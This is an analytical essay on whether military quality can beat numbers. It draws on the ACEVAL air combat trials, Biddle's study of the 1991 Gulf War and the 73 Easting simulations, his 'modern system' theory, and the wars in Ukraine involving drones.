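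In both series, F-15s or F-14s fought F-5Es, small, cheap fighters that stood in for the Soviet aircraft. AIMVAL had more than 1,000 trials and ACEVAL had 720. The ACEVAL fights ranged from one against one to four against four, and in some of them the F-5Es outnumbered their opponents two to one. Instruments tracked every plane, computers calculated whether each simulated missile would have hit, and observers on the ground told pilots when they had been shot down.

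The main result of ACEVAL was that the exchange ratio moved toward one as the number of fighters in an engagement increased. The F-15s and F-14s lost their advantage in crowded fights, whichever side had more aircraft.

The likely reason is that pilots in a crowded sky can't keep track of everyone. In *Pitfalls in Fighter Force Planning*, Lambeth (1985) describes watching a 1980 mock battle off California from the back seat of an F-5. F-14s, the largest targets in the sky, were among the first aircraft shot down. The pilots compared notes afterward and found that about half of the shots had gone unnoticed. Lambeth also cites an F-5 pilot who spent two weeks flying against F-15s, usually with six F-5s against four to six F-15s. The F-15s came out slightly ahead overall, but their exchange ratio fell below one to one once the fight closed to short range.

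This seems to conflict with Nigel Ward's view, mentioned earlier, that the larger group gets confused. Both effects may be real. A small group has fewer friendly aircraft to keep track of, but it still has to watch every enemy, because one unseen missile can kill even the best pilot.

*The (rigged?) ACEVAL/AIMEVAL air combat evaluations 1975 -1978*, a forum post by overscan (PaulMM), reports an official conclusion that the better fighters, when outnumbered, could expect at best two kills per loss in fights at visual range. The source is weak, but the figure is plausible. If it is right, a force outnumbered two to one could at best destroy all the enemy's aircraft while losing all its own.

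### Were the trials fair?

Almost everyone involved found something to object to in the rules, and several of the rules probably helped the F-5Es:

- Pilots of the advanced fighters had to see and identify a target before firing at it, partly because the instrumented range was only 30 miles across. This took away much of the value of their long-range radars and missiles.
- The F-5Es carried a simulated missile that could hit an opponent from any direction. It represented what planners expected the Soviets to have in 1985.
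- The Air Force and Navy couldn't agree on how hard their new fighters were to destroy, so the computers treated both as if they were F-4s, the older plane they were replacing.

One change went the other way. The Navy fitted its F-14s with a television sight that let crews identify targets from farther away, and the Air Force protested that this was unfair.

Both sides of a later argument about military spending used the results. Critics known as the Reformers pointed out that four F-5s cost about as much as one F-15, and concluded that the United States should buy many cheap fighters. Others concluded that American fighters needed better radars and missiles to stay out of crowded short-range fights. An internal Pentagon review in 1981 called both tests badly flawed.

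The commander of the advanced fighters thought measuring the influence of numbers was "probably an impossible task." According to one analyst, quantities such as the number of aircraft explained only about 10 to 20 percent of the variation in outcomes, and human factors had more than five times the effect of the force ratio. Pilots on both sides kept inventing new tactics, so neither side held an advantage for long. The trials are therefore good evidence that a technical advantage can shrink in a crowded fight between skilled opponents, but poor evidence of what an F-15 was worth in a real war, where it could fire from far away.

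### Real air campaigns

Those restrictions were absent in the air war over Iraq in 1991. *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat* (Stillion, 2015) counts 33 Iraqi planes shot down for the loss of one American fighter. The ratio was 11 to 1 in the first three days, when the Iraqis were still trying to defend their airspace. American crews had achieved only about 2 to 1 over North Vietnam.

Few of these fights resembled the ones in Nevada. Nearly half took place beyond visual range, and only four involved much maneuvering. In 27 of the 33 cases, large radar aircraft had found and identified the Iraqi plane before the American fighters detected it, so the Americans could often choose how to attack.

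But the Coalition was not outnumbered. On the first day it flew more than 1,300 combat missions into Iraq, while the Iraqis flew just over 100 fighter sorties. Under the square law, a force with 13 times the enemy's numbers should get an exchange ratio of 13 to 1 even if its pilots are no better. This calculation overstates the effect of numbers, because many of the Coalition planes were bombers, but it shows that a lopsided result is not necessarily strong evidence of better quality.

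The Israeli air force is a better example of quality beating numbers. Lambeth writes that its enemies had up to four times as many aircraft, of similar performance, and that it still won by astonishing margins, which he credits to the skill of its people. But the four-to-one ratio seems to compare whole air forces, and the odds in any particular fight may have been much closer.

Gilbert (2011), in *Strategic Implications of US Fighter Force Reductions*, used a simulation based on Lanchester's equations to estimate how heavily American fighters could be outnumbered and still win. He concluded that they needed at least half as many fighters as an enemy with advanced technology. His estimate depends on kill rates he assigned by scoring each aircraft's capabilities, and on Lanchester's square law, which real air combat does not seem to follow.

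### Odds, results and implied multipliers

The table below estimates a quality multiplier for each case. Under the linear law, the multiplier equals the loss exchange ratio. Under the square law, it equals that ratio times the enemy's numerical advantage, because a larger force would inflict more losses even if its members were no better. The multipliers describe casualty rates, so by Dupuy's rule the matching CEVs are roughly their square roots. The multipliers also include the effects of defensive positions, aircraft and anything else that affected losses.

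| Case | Enemy's numbers ÷ better side's | Result for the better side | Implied multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germans attacking at Kursk, 21 engagements near even odds | 1.0 | 3.7 enemies lost per loss | About 4 |
| Germans defending at Kursk, 12 engagements near even odds | 1.0 | 3.9 enemies lost per loss | About 4 |
| Israelis attacking, 26 engagements at low odds | 1.1 | Won 22; 3.6 enemies lost per loss | About 4 |
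| Israelis defending, all 18 engagements | 3.0 | Lost 6; 2.8 enemies lost per loss | 2.8 (linear) to 8.5 (square) |
| Israelis defending, where Arab attackers had about an even chance | About 4 | Won about half | 4 (linear) to 16 (square) |
| F-15s and F-14s in ACEVAL, when outnumbered | Up to 2 | At best 2 kills per loss | At most 2 (linear) to 4 (square) |
| Coalition aircraft over Iraq, 1991 | Far below 1 | 33 kills for 1 loss | Unclear, because the Coalition had many more aircraft |

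## Why was the 1991 Gulf War so one-sided?

The Coalition lost so few soldiers in 1991 probably because the Iraqis made many mistakes, Coalition weapons made those mistakes unusually damaging, and Coalition troops were skilled enough to exploit them. Stephen Biddle proposed this explanation, which fits the records of the battles better than explanations based on weapons, skill or numbers alone. Other analysts dispute it, and part of the evidence for it is a simulation of a single battle.

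### The size of the surprise

The Coalition sent 795,000 troops and lost about 240 of them, or one in 3,300. Biddle calculates that this loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in the 1967 war and less than a twentieth of Germany's in its quick victories over Poland and France. The rate includes everyone in the theater, many of whom never came near the fighting, so it understates the danger to front-line troops.

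Hardly anyone expected losses this low. According to the Dupuy Institute, military medical staff reportedly told American leaders in December 1990 to expect 20,000 casualties, including 7,000 killed. In the end, 148 Americans died. Of the published forecasts that Biddle reviewed, the closest was too high by a factor of three, and most by a factor of more than ten.

The Coalition was not outnumbered in the war as a whole. The wartime American estimate was 547,000 Iraqi troops in and around Kuwait, and Grant (1991), a newspaper article published days after the fighting stopped, described the two forces as equal in size. A later survey commissioned by the US Air Force estimated that the Iraqis had 200,000 to 220,000 troops on the eve of the ground invasion. If that is right, the Coalition outnumbered them by nearly four to one. The useful evidence about quality comes from individual battles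 in which the Coalition did not have this advantage.

### Battles at even odds or worse

After almost six weeks of bombing, the ground invasion began on February 24. American marines attacked Kuwait from the south, while two corps farther west swung around the end of the Iraqi line in the "left hook". Most of the Iraqi conscripts at the border surrendered. The Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, moved into blocking positions with several other armored divisions to protect the army's retreat. The US VII Corps began attacking them on February 26.

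At 73 Easting, three American cavalry troops ran into a Republican Guard brigade in a sandstorm. *73 Easting* (Orlansky and Thorpe, 1992) puts the Iraqi advantage in numbers at three to one, but *73 Easting Battle Replication* (Christenson and Zirkle, 1992) lists 91 Iraqi tanks and infantry fighting vehicles against 65 American ones, or 1.4 to 1. The lower figure is safer because it comes from a vehicle-by-vehicle count.

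In the storm, ordinary sights worked out to about 600 meters at most and sometimes only 100, while the Americans' heat-sensing sights worked out to 1,500 meters or more. Aircraft could not help in that weather. The Iraqi outposts sent no warning, and a captured lieutenant said he first knew of the attack when the turret blew off the tank next to him. In one part of the battlefield, the Americans saw no return fire for 18 minutes after they reached the main Iraqi position. The result was the loss exchange ratio of 113 to 1 described earlier.

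At Medina Ridge, a larger battle, an American armored brigade attacked a Guard brigade of about the same size, which held prepared positions on a front of less than 10 kilometers. Commanders normally consider even odds very poor for an attack. In 40 minutes the Americans destroyed the brigade's armor, killed 340 Iraqis and captured 55. Biddle reports no American casualties.

Two other battles were similarly one-sided. At a place the Americans called Objective Norfolk, two battalions destroyed more than 100 armored vehicles and lost two of their own. At Wadi al Batin, one battalion destroyed more than 160 and lost fewer than six.

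Under the square law, a force outnumbered 1.4 to 1 needs a quality multiplier of about 2, and more to offset the defenders' positions. The Americans clearly had far more than they needed, so we can't use these battles to work out the smallest edge that would have won. They are more useful for finding out where such a large edge came from.

### Why no single cause is enough

Right after the war, many people credited the victory to high-tech weapons. Rochlin and Demchak describe this widespread enthusiasm, along with critics' warnings that much of the fighting had resembled a training exercise. A Chinese military encyclopedia drew lessons about electronic warfare, air attack, deception, fortifications and supply. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) points out that the encyclopedia left out training.

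Biddle tested five explanations separately. The first was that air power had destroyed the Iraqi army, or its will to fight, before the ground war began. Bombing destroyed about 48 percent of Iraqi tanks in the theater but less than 24 percent of the Republican Guard's. About 2,000 tanks and 2,100 other armored vehicles survived, and Biddle estimates that at least 600 of each fought back.

Biddle compares the Iraqi armored vehicles that fought, 1,200 by his lowest estimate, with the Arab armies of 1967, which had 2,250 tanks and destroyed about 300 Israeli ones. At that rate, 1,200 Iraqi vehicles would have destroyed about 160 Coalition vehicles, but the Iraqis destroyed only about 40. After accounting for bombing, a fourfold gap remains if that estimate is correct, and a gap of about fourteenfold if every surviving vehicle fought. The comparison is crude because weapons other than armored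 vehicles also destroy tanks, but a fourfold gap is much easier to explain than the casualty figures for the whole war.

Press (2001), in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War*, also concludes that air power was "neither sufficient nor necessary" for the victory. He gives more weight to the training and equipment of American and British ground troops.

The new American tank, the M1A1, had heat-sensing sights, strong armor and a powerful gun. But the marines mostly used tanks from the 1960s without these features, and they lost fewer tanks than the Army, both in total and as a share of their tanks. Thinly armored American and British troop carriers also fought at close range with few losses.

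Biddle adds that at the National Training Center, the resident opposing force almost always beats visiting units equipped with M1A1s, even though it simulates a force with T-72s, the older Soviet-designed tanks that the Guard used. This is weaker evidence than the marines' record, because the resident force fights on the same ground repeatedly.

The left hook does not explain the low losses either. It brought VII Corps around the border defenses, but the corps then attacked the Guard head-on, from the direction the Guard expected. The marines attacked straight through the border defenses and also lost few people. Iraq's shortage of troops is also a weak explanation, because the Coalition did just as well in battles where it had no local advantage in numbers.

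The remaining possible explanation is skill. Biddle agrees that the Coalition's soldiers were far better than the Iraqis. But three other forces were also far better than their opponents, and their loss rates were at least ten times the Coalition's: the Israelis in 1967, the British who fought the Italians in North Africa in 1941, and the Royal Marines who fought Argentine conscripts in 1982. This is the least certain of his five arguments because, as he acknowledges, skill is hard to measure, so the gap in 1991 may have been wider than in those wars.

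### How weapons raised the price of mistakes

Biddle argues that skill and technology multiplied each other's effects. Badly prepared defenses have always led to heavy losses, but the losses were much heavier against the weapons of 1991.

Iraqi crews piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. This would have been a minor mistake against foot soldiers with light machine guns. But in the open desert, the piles showed American gunners where to aim from thousands of meters away. American crews reported seeing rounds pass through the sand, through the vehicle behind it and off into the distance.

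The lack of warning mattered because weeks of air attacks had taught Iraqi crews that their vehicles were the main targets. They left few people in the vehicles and ran to shelters at the first explosion. When the explosions came from American tanks, many crews were in bunkers or running back to their vehicles. The Marine Corps estimated that most of the armored vehicles it destroyed were empty. The air attacks therefore helped the ground troops greatly, even where they had destroyed few tanks.

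The Iraqis made other mistakes. They laid hardly any mines in front of the Guard's positions, and their artillery could not hit moving units. When they counterattacked after dark at 73 Easting, they did not scout the American positions first and made little effort to cover their advance with artillery or smoke.

The Coalition may not have needed better weapons than the Iraqis. Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, suspects that the result would have been similar if the Iraqis had used American equipment with the same lack of skill. On this view, the result depended on how much damage the attackers' weapons could do to a careless defender. He contrasts 1991 with March 1918, when German assault troops were more skilled than the British and at least as well equipped. The Germans broke through, but their loss rate was at least 100 times that of the Americans in 1991.

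### Refighting the battle on a computer

Researchers recorded 73 Easting in unusual detail. They surveyed the battlefield soon afterward, interviewed the participants and studied the radio traffic. Biddle then used Janus, an Army simulation that represents each vehicle separately, to refight the battle with some conditions changed.

He varied two Iraqi mistakes (poor positions and lack of warning) and two American technologies (heat-sensing sights and control of the air). In one version he also made the American advance less skillful. The Americans had 68 armored vehicles in the real battle.

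| Iraqi mistakes | American advantages | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Poor positions, no warning (as in the real battle) | Sights and control of the air | 2 |
| Neither | Sights and control of the air | Almost 50 |
| No warning | Sights and control of the air | 5 |
| Poor positions | Sights and control of the air | About 2 |
| Poor positions | Control of the air only | 39 |
| Poor positions, no warning | Control of the air only | 16 |
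| Poor positions, no warning | Neither | 40 |
| Poor positions, no warning | Sights and control of the air, but a straggling advance | More than 25 |

In the simulation, correcting both mistakes led to almost 50 American losses. Better positions alone raised losses by 3, and a warning alone barely changed them, so correcting both would have led to about 5 losses if the effects simply added up.

Either mistake was enough to ruin the defense, so the Iraqis gained almost nothing by correcting only one. Tanks on the surface were destroyed at long range even if their crews were ready, and well-dug-in tanks were still destroyed at short range if they had no crews.

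The value of the technology also depended on the Iraqis' mistakes. When the Iraqis were in poor positions, the Americans lost 14 more vehicles without their sights than with them if the Iraqis had no warning, and about 37 more if the Iraqis had been warned.

Surprise seems to have hurt the Iraqis only because of the air campaign. Control of the air could not keep crews out of their vehicles once they had a warning, so the version with 39 American losses is in effect a fight without either technology. The Americans lost almost the same number, 40, when they had neither technology but the Iraqis were surprised.

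In the last version, the Americans arrived in nine small groups strung out over about 30 kilometers. Each group could destroy some Iraqi vehicles from far away, but not enough before coming within range of the rest. Lanchester had warned against dividing a force in this way.

The simulation also suggests how much a quality multiplier can depend on the opponent. In the version closest to the real battle, the Americans destroyed 86 vehicles and lost 2, a ratio of 43 to 1. Against Iraqis who made neither mistake, they destroyed about 30 and lost almost 50, a ratio of 0.6 to 1. With odds of 1.4 to 1, the square law gives a multiplier of about 60 in the first case and about 0.8 in the second, about a seventyfold difference.

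Biddle suggests that new weapons may be widening the gap between skilled and unskilled armies while having much less effect on battles between equally skilled ones.

### What the critics said

The journal *International Security* published three replies to Biddle in 1997, and he answered them in detail.

Daryl Press argued that either the Coalition's better technology or its better skill would have produced a rout on its own. He cited the battle at the Burqan oil field in Kuwait as evidence that skill was enough, because marines with older equipment beat an Iraqi attack there without loss. For technology, he cited Wadi al Batin, where Iraqi tanks firing from very close range could not get through the front armor of the M1A1.

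Biddle replied that the marines at Burqan were mostly defending, and skilled defenders have often repelled attacks with few losses. The puzzle was how the Coalition could attack prepared positions with so few losses. He estimated that at Wadi al Batin, at least 76 Iraqi T-72s scored 4 to 11 hits at point-blank range. They still destroyed four M1A1s by hitting the sides or rear, where the armor is thinner. Better gunners in better positions would presumably have destroyed more.

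Biddle's argument about these two battles is stronger, but he and Press were partly answering different questions. Press wanted to explain why the victory was one-sided, and Biddle why losses were at a record low. Biddle accepts that superior skill alone produced a one-sided victory for Israel in 1967. Press's question is more useful for judging whether a smaller force can win, because an army can lose ten times as many soldiers as the Coalition did and still win easily.

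Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts thought the Coalition won because it had a much better picture of what was happening, which they called situation awareness. They connected this with *friction*, the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term for the confusion and mishaps that make simple things difficult in war. In *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, Watts also uses the Gulf War as evidence that friction persists despite modern technology. Mahnken and Watts objected that Biddle relied almost entirely on one simulated battle and neglected air power, which they thought had made the surviving Iraqi units irrelevant to the outcome.

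He answered that the supposedly blinded Iraqis had managed to move about five divisions into VII Corps's path. They had also fought badly against Iran in the 1980s, when they faced no serious threat from the air, so bombing could not have caused all their mistakes. The simulation filled only about 8 of his article's 40 pages. The Iraqis had surprised the Coalition at Burqan and at the Saudi town of Khafji, but lost heavily both times.

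The two theories are hard to separate in practice. An outpost's failure to report an attack is a mistake in Biddle's theory and a loss of situation awareness in the other. Biddle thought good awareness came from combining skilled people with the right equipment, and saw no conflict with his own view.

Thomas Keaney, who gave most of the credit to air power, objected that 73 Easting was unusual because the Iraqis rarely massed so many troops in one place. Biddle pointed out that the blocking force had at least 1,200 armored vehicles on a front of more than 80 kilometers. 73 Easting involved about 100 of those vehicles and 15 kilometers of that front, and the other battles against this force had similar results.

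Keaney also argued that even if the Iraqi brigade had beaten the cavalry, the American divisions coming up behind would have crushed it. Biddle replied that his subject was American losses, not who would have won. That is a fair defense of his article, but it means the version with almost 50 losses does not show that better Iraqi tactics would have changed the outcome of the war.

### What a simulation of one battle can show

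If the model is realistic, a simulation can show that a proposed cause would be enough to produce a result, but it can't rule out other causes that would have produced the same result. Several of Biddle's figures also depend on details of the model.

In the Janus simulation, the Iraqi crews had American standards of gunnery and discipline in everything except the two mistakes. Correcting those mistakes therefore produced an opponent about as skilled as the Americans but with worse equipment. The real Iraqis could not have destroyed 50 American vehicles just by digging deeper and posting better lookouts.

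The type of position also mattered a great deal. Biddle's well-prepared tanks sat on ramps, completely hidden until their crews saw a target, and then drove up to fire. When the Army ran its own version with the turrets always showing, the results were much closer to those in which the Iraqis corrected only one mistake.

The American vehicles also followed their historical routes in every version, except for some delays in the straggling version. McMaster told researchers that his plan would have been the same under the changed conditions, but a commander who had lost 20 vehicles might well have stopped or turned back.

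Christenson and Zirkle, who built the original Janus model of the battle, changed other conditions and averaged three runs of each version. In clear weather, the two sides lost about the same number of vehicles. When both sides had heat-sensing sights, the Americans lost nearly two vehicles for every Iraqi one.

They also turned the Iraqi vehicles to face the attack, since many had been pointing in other directions. This made little difference when only the Americans had the sights, but when both sides had them, it led the Americans to lose about 65 of their 67 vehicles. A small improvement in tactics was therefore decisive only when the Iraqis also had the sights, which supports Biddle's point about combined effects.

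They concluded that better sights were a major cause of the American victory. The clear-weather version is weaker evidence about the real battle, because the Americans could have called in aircraft in clear weather. The model matched the real losses, but it had the Americans fire 477 tank rounds, compared with 125 in reality, partly because it lacked data on their best ammunition.

In *Recreating the Battle of 73 Easting in a Constructive Combat Model*, Daniels and Petty (2012) later simulated the main American attacks with a different program. The simulated Iraqis destroyed too many American vehicles until the researchers cut the accuracy of the T-72's gun to 10 percent of its original value and that of the Iraqi infantry vehicles' gun to 25 percent. They made these cuts only to match the real result, although the program's developers thought that poor Iraqi training, leadership and motivation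 could explain them.

Daniels and Petty had also limited every sight on both sides to 1,000 meters, which removed most of the American advantage in seeing through the storm. The Iraqis in their model could see the Americans but rarely hit them, while those in Janus could shoot well but usually couldn't see far enough. Both models reproduced the battle, so the result alone does not show which explanation is right. The few hits at Wadi al Batin suggest that the real Iraqis had trouble both seeing and shooting accurately.

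Daniels and Petty also raise the possibility that 73 Easting was a fluke and that most repeats of the battle would have been less one-sided. The similar results at Medina Ridge, Objective Norfolk and Wadi al Batin make this unlikely.

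## Does the edge come from weapons or from how forces are used?

How an army uses its weapons usually matters more than how many it has or how advanced they are. Biddle argues this in *Military Power*, which extends his account of the Gulf War to land warfare since 1918. His evidence is good for battles between a skilled army and an unskilled one, but thinner for battles between two skilled armies. The millions of drones in Ukraine may also have changed how far his thesis holds.

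### The modern system

By 1914, machine guns and artillery could destroy almost any large body of troops that crossed open ground. By 1918, the armies on the Western Front had found ways to fight without exposing themselves much, which Biddle calls the *modern system*. Weapons have since gained range and accuracy, but Biddle argues that they are still far deadlier to troops in the open than to troops who hide and spread out.

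In an attack, small groups move separately from one piece of cover to the next, while others fire at the defenders to keep their heads down. Infantry, tanks and artillery work together so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. Infantry can clear antitank gunners out of a wood, for example, and a tank can knock out the machine gun that has pinned the infantry down. The commander masses troops at one part of the front and accepts being weaker elsewhere.

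In defense, troops hide their positions and spread them over a deep zone instead of a single line, and the commander holds back a large reserve. An attacker that breaks through the first positions finds more behind them, and by then its troops are tired and far from their own artillery. Meanwhile, the reserve has time to arrive.

A made-up example shows why this reduces the effect of firepower. Suppose a weapon kills 20 percent of exposed soldiers in an hour. An army of 1,000 that crosses a field all at once loses 200, while one that never exposes more than 50 soldiers at a time loses 10. With a weapon three times as deadly, those losses rise to 600 and 30, which ruins only the first army. If the two armies fought each other with the same weapon, the careful one would have a quality multiplier of 20 without any better equipment, as long as hiding did not reduce its own fire.

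Biddle thinks the value of numbers also depends on these methods, because a large army that attacks in the open won't survive long enough to use its size.

### Why many armies don't adopt it

Some armies still haven't adopted the modern system, though they have had a century to copy it. Biddle argues that this is because it is difficult to carry out and politically hard to adopt. Defending in depth means giving up some territory at first, which is hard for a government to accept if its citizens live there. A large reserve trained to counterattack can look to the neighbors like preparation for an invasion. Short-service conscripts have little time to learn complicated tactics, and military bureaucracies often prefer buying hardware to paying for training.

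The methods also require junior officers to act on their own judgment. A dictator who fears a coup may not want officers like that, and divisions of class or ethnicity can make commanders unwilling to trust their subordinates.

These barriers are hard to measure across countries. When Grauer and Horowitz (2012) tested Biddle's theory in *What Determines Military Victory?*, they measured relations between governments and their armies by whether a country had recently had a coup, which is a common method. *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War* calls the lack of good measures a major obstacle to this kind of research. Recent coups seem a poor guide to me, because a ruler who has made officers too timid to fight well may also have made them too timid to rebel.

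Culture may be another barrier. In *Culture and Military Effectiveness*, Fowler (2016) found that four cultural traits, including risk aversion and deference to the group, explained more of the variation in relative casualties than material or institutional factors alone. He took the traits from a 2004 study of 62 societies, but one of his battles dates from 1905, so he has to assume that national cultures change slowly.

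### Biddle's three cases

Biddle tested his theory on three operations. According to Owens (2006), in *Transformation*, Biddle chose cases that seemed to favor the rival theories, which explain victory by numbers or technology.

In March 1918, the Germans attacked the British on the Somme in Operation Michael. They had few tanks and only a limited advantage in numbers, and the dominant weapons of the time supposedly favored the defense. The Germans broke through but could not turn this into a decisive victory. Biddle attributes the breakthrough to their use of the modern system and the shallowness of the British defenses. He thinks fog and the massing of German troops are not enough to explain it.

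Operation Goodwood, in July 1944, was the reverse. The British attacked in Normandy with far more tanks, aircraft and troops than the Germans had, but failed to break through. Their tanks advanced on a narrow front, exposed and with too little infantry support, into a deep and well-hidden defense with large reserves. In three days Britain lost more than a third of its armor on the continent.

Historians disagree about whether Montgomery, the British commander, meant to break through. If he only wanted to tie down German tanks, the lack of a breakthrough is weaker evidence for Biddle. That aim would not explain the British tank losses as easily.

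The third case is the Gulf War, in which Coalition troops used the modern system and the Iraqis did not. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Biddle* (2006), Biddle accepts that numbers and technology can sometimes outweigh better methods, and that the Coalition's technology would probably have won in 1991 regardless of methods.

The three cases are good evidence that numbers and weapons don't determine results on their own. But in each, only one side used the modern system well, so the cases can't test Biddle's prediction that numbers and technology make only a modest difference when both armies use it.

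### Statistics, equations and the 2003 war

Biddle also studied data on many wars. National income, population, military spending and troop numbers predicted the winner little better than a coin flip, and measures of technology were also weak predictors. He concluded that the statistics fit his theory better than rival theories, although his results for the amount of ground gained were mixed.

The failure of the simple measures is only indirect support, because countries, like armies, may avoid fights they expect to lose. A country's income is also a poor measure of the force it sent to a particular fight.

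Biddle then wrote the theory as a formal model, in which the effect of extra troops or newer weapons depends on how each side fights. Both make a large difference against an exposed enemy and a small one against an enemy that uses the modern system. The model makes the theory precise but does not test it, because this pattern follows from his assumptions about exposure. The simulation of 73 Easting produced the same pattern, but it has the weaknesses described earlier.

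Biddle also studied the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many people credited the invaders' light losses to American speed, precision and information. He drew on 176 interviews with participants from both sides and concluded that Iraqi weaknesses may have been just as necessary. Many Iraqi soldiers had decided not to fight before the Americans reached them. One battalion had 520 soldiers before the war and 150 when its commander surrendered. He had shown his officers the surrender plans before the bombing started.

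This is evidence against explanations based only on technology, but it doesn't clearly support the modern system, because soldiers who go home have not been beaten by better tactics.

### Is the argument circular?

No battle can disprove the theory if victory is the only evidence that the winner used its forces well, and it is easy to judge force employment by the result alone. Biddle was aware of this danger. The Dupuy Institute notes that he criticized the study of war in general for resting on weak empirical knowledge.

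He measured things that an analyst could observe without knowing who won. For his historical cases, he recorded how deep the defenses were, what share of the troops the commander kept in reserve and how wide a front the attackers chose. In his study of the 2003 war, he defined skill as the ability to use a specific list of techniques to reduce exposure to enemy fire, then checked whether each side used them. This improves on Dupuy's CEV, which analysts calculate from the result of the battle.

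The method works better for defense than for attack. Historians can measure the depth of a position on a good map, but they have to judge how well tanks and infantry worked together, and knowing the result may make them generous to the winners. In a *Journal of Strategic Studies* symposium on *Military Power*, Horowitz and Rosen (2005), in *Evolution or Revolution?*, called the book a major contribution to the analysis of military power. Even so, the best protection against this circularity is a prediction made before the battle, and Biddle made one about Ukraine.

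### Ukraine in 2022 and 2023

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. By that autumn many commentators believed that cheap precision weapons had made large attacks impossible. Biddle (2022), in *Ukraine and the Future of Offensive Maneuver*, replied that the results had varied too much for that:

- Russia took more than 110,000 square kilometers in less than a month.
- Ukraine retook more than 50,000 around Kyiv in March and early April.
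- Neither side gained much in the late spring and summer.
- In September, Ukraine retook more than 6,000 near Kharkiv in less than two weeks, while its attack at Kherson made little progress for over a month.

Both armies had drones and guided missiles throughout, so the weapons alone can't explain why one attack succeeded and another failed. Biddle's explanation is that the Russians had put their better units in deep, prepared positions at Kherson and weaker units in thin ones at Kharkiv.

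This argument is strong, but it does not fully separate the effect of force employment from the effect of numbers. Biddle himself says the Russians had too few troops to defend everywhere, and with a larger army they might not have left Kharkiv so weakly defended.

In the same article, published in November 2022, he wrote that deep, prepared defenses backed by supplies and reserves remained very hard to break through. By late spring 2023 the Russians had built such defenses, as Biddle later described in *How Russia Stopped Ukraine's Momentum*. Ukraine attacked them that summer. *Seizing the Initiative in Ukraine*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calculates that the Ukrainians advanced an average of 90 meters a day on the southern front at the peak of the offensive. At that rate, an army would need about three years to cover 100 kilometers. In some places the Russians had widened their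 minefields from 120 meters to 500.

The prediction was right, but it depended on knowing what the defenses would look like. In November, Biddle had also thought further Ukrainian gains were likely. Anyone who believed that new weapons favored the defense would also have expected the 2023 offensive to fail.

The offensive fits Biddle's wider claim that when both sides are skilled, battles are slow and costly, and an attacker with superior numbers can take ground only a little at a time. His other examples include the Allied attacks on the Gothic Line in Italy in 1944 and 1945 and the Iranian attacks on Basra in 1987. The Basra example is curious because the defenders were the Iraqis, whose army did so badly four years later. An army that has not mastered the rest of the modern system may still be able to stop an unskilled attacker by digging in deeply.

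In theory, an outnumbered army has better prospects defending than attacking. From good positions, it can hold off a larger force for a long time, but better weapons are unlikely to get it through an enemy that has dug in properly.

### Have drones changed the balance?

Most of Biddle's evidence from Ukraine predates the mass use of drones. Zagorodnyuk (2026), Ukraine's defense minister in 2019 and 2020, argues in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* that drones have since changed how wars work. He writes that Ukraine reportedly made and deployed 4 million drones in 2025, and that its drone units inflict more than 80 percent of enemy casualties with 20 percent of the army's personnel. Troops who gather for a large attack usually take losses before they reach the enemy, so the Russians have mostly switched to assault groups of a few soldiers. According to the Australian Army Research Centre,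 drones provide 86 percent of the targeting data available to Ukrainian commanders.

If Zagorodnyuk's percentages are right, the average member of a drone unit accounts for about 16 times as many casualties as the average soldier outside one. Kasapoglu, in *Ukraine's Drone War*, similarly writes that drones let small formations achieve far more than their personnel numbers suggest. Whether this is quality beating numbers depends on whether one counts soldiers or weapons, because the drone units are a small force with millions of weapons.

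Drones may also have replaced artillery as the main cause of casualties without making the battlefield much deadlier. In Military Times' *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023), Biddle assumed that artillery, often guided by drones, had caused 85 percent of Russian casualties up to then. From that assumption and Ukraine's estimate of Russian losses, he calculated about 8 casualties per hundred rounds, compared with about 3 in the Second World War and 2 in the First. Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half of their original tanks in a year and a half, while Germany lost 113 percent of its starting number in 1943 alone.

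He concluded that the change was evolutionary, because armies adapt to new weapons by spreading out and hiding. A similar calculation for drones gives a similar answer. If Russia suffered 400,000 casualties in 2025, roughly the number Ukraine claims, and drones caused 80 percent of them, then Ukraine's 4 million drones caused 8 casualties per hundred drones. The rate for attack drones must be higher, since some of the 4 million only carried cameras.

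But I don't think these rates settle the matter. The difference between eight casualties per hundred rounds and three is larger than Biddle suggests. More importantly, casualties per shot can stay low because soldiers avoid exposing themselves. If no one dares to mass for an attack, the war is very different from that of 1944, regardless of how many shots it takes to hit someone.

By Biddle's standard, a weapon would make the modern system obsolete only if it could reliably find and destroy targets in any terrain, however well they hid. Drones do not meet this standard, because small Russian groups still creep forward by dispersing and hiding, which are modern-system methods. But the modern system also requires attackers to concentrate troops at a chosen point, and Zagorodnyuk's evidence suggests that drones have made this extremely dangerous. Drones may therefore have weakened the system's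 offensive methods while leaving its defensive ones effective. Zagorodnyuk thinks drones favor the defense for now, though perhaps not permanently.

Drones could also make battles fit the square law more closely. Ground forces have had to spread out to survive, which makes it hard for a larger army to use all its firepower at once. Drone operators can stay miles apart and still attack the same target, so the side with more drones might get the full benefit of its numbers. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, an article from the US Army War College, argues instead that drones have upended the rules of mass that Lanchester and Hughes described.

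Another possibility is that drones look powerful because the armies facing them are not very good at attacking. Salinas and LeVay (2026), in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, cite the historian Jeremy Black's remark that "the age of cavalry was really the age of bad infantry". On this view, a better-trained army might still break through. Zagorodnyuk is skeptical, and reports that exercises and war games in 2025 showed NATO was badly unprepared for an attack with masses of drones. This is worrying, but it does not show what NATO troops could do after a year of practice.

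The movement of the front lines doesn't show which of these views is right. *Innovation and Adaptation* (Bolton and Nagl, 2026) describes 2024 as a year of minimal territorial gains and enormous losses, mostly Russian. Biddle would expect this when both armies have deep defenses, and Zagorodnyuk would expect it when drones constantly watch both sides.

Attacks on weak defenses are more informative, because Biddle expects them to succeed even where drones are common. In August 2024, Ukrainian troops surprised a thinly defended stretch of the Russian border and quickly overran part of the Kursk region. This supports Biddle's view, but it was a single attack, and both sides have built many more drones since.

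The two men agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Zagorodnyuk credits the way Ukrainian units use their drones. He does not think the drones themselves are remarkable, and many are deliberately simple. The units share a digital map that combines reports from drones, satellites and soldiers, and operators repair and modify their own equipment, sometimes putting a new design into use within days. An enemy could buy the same drones and still fight much less well with them.

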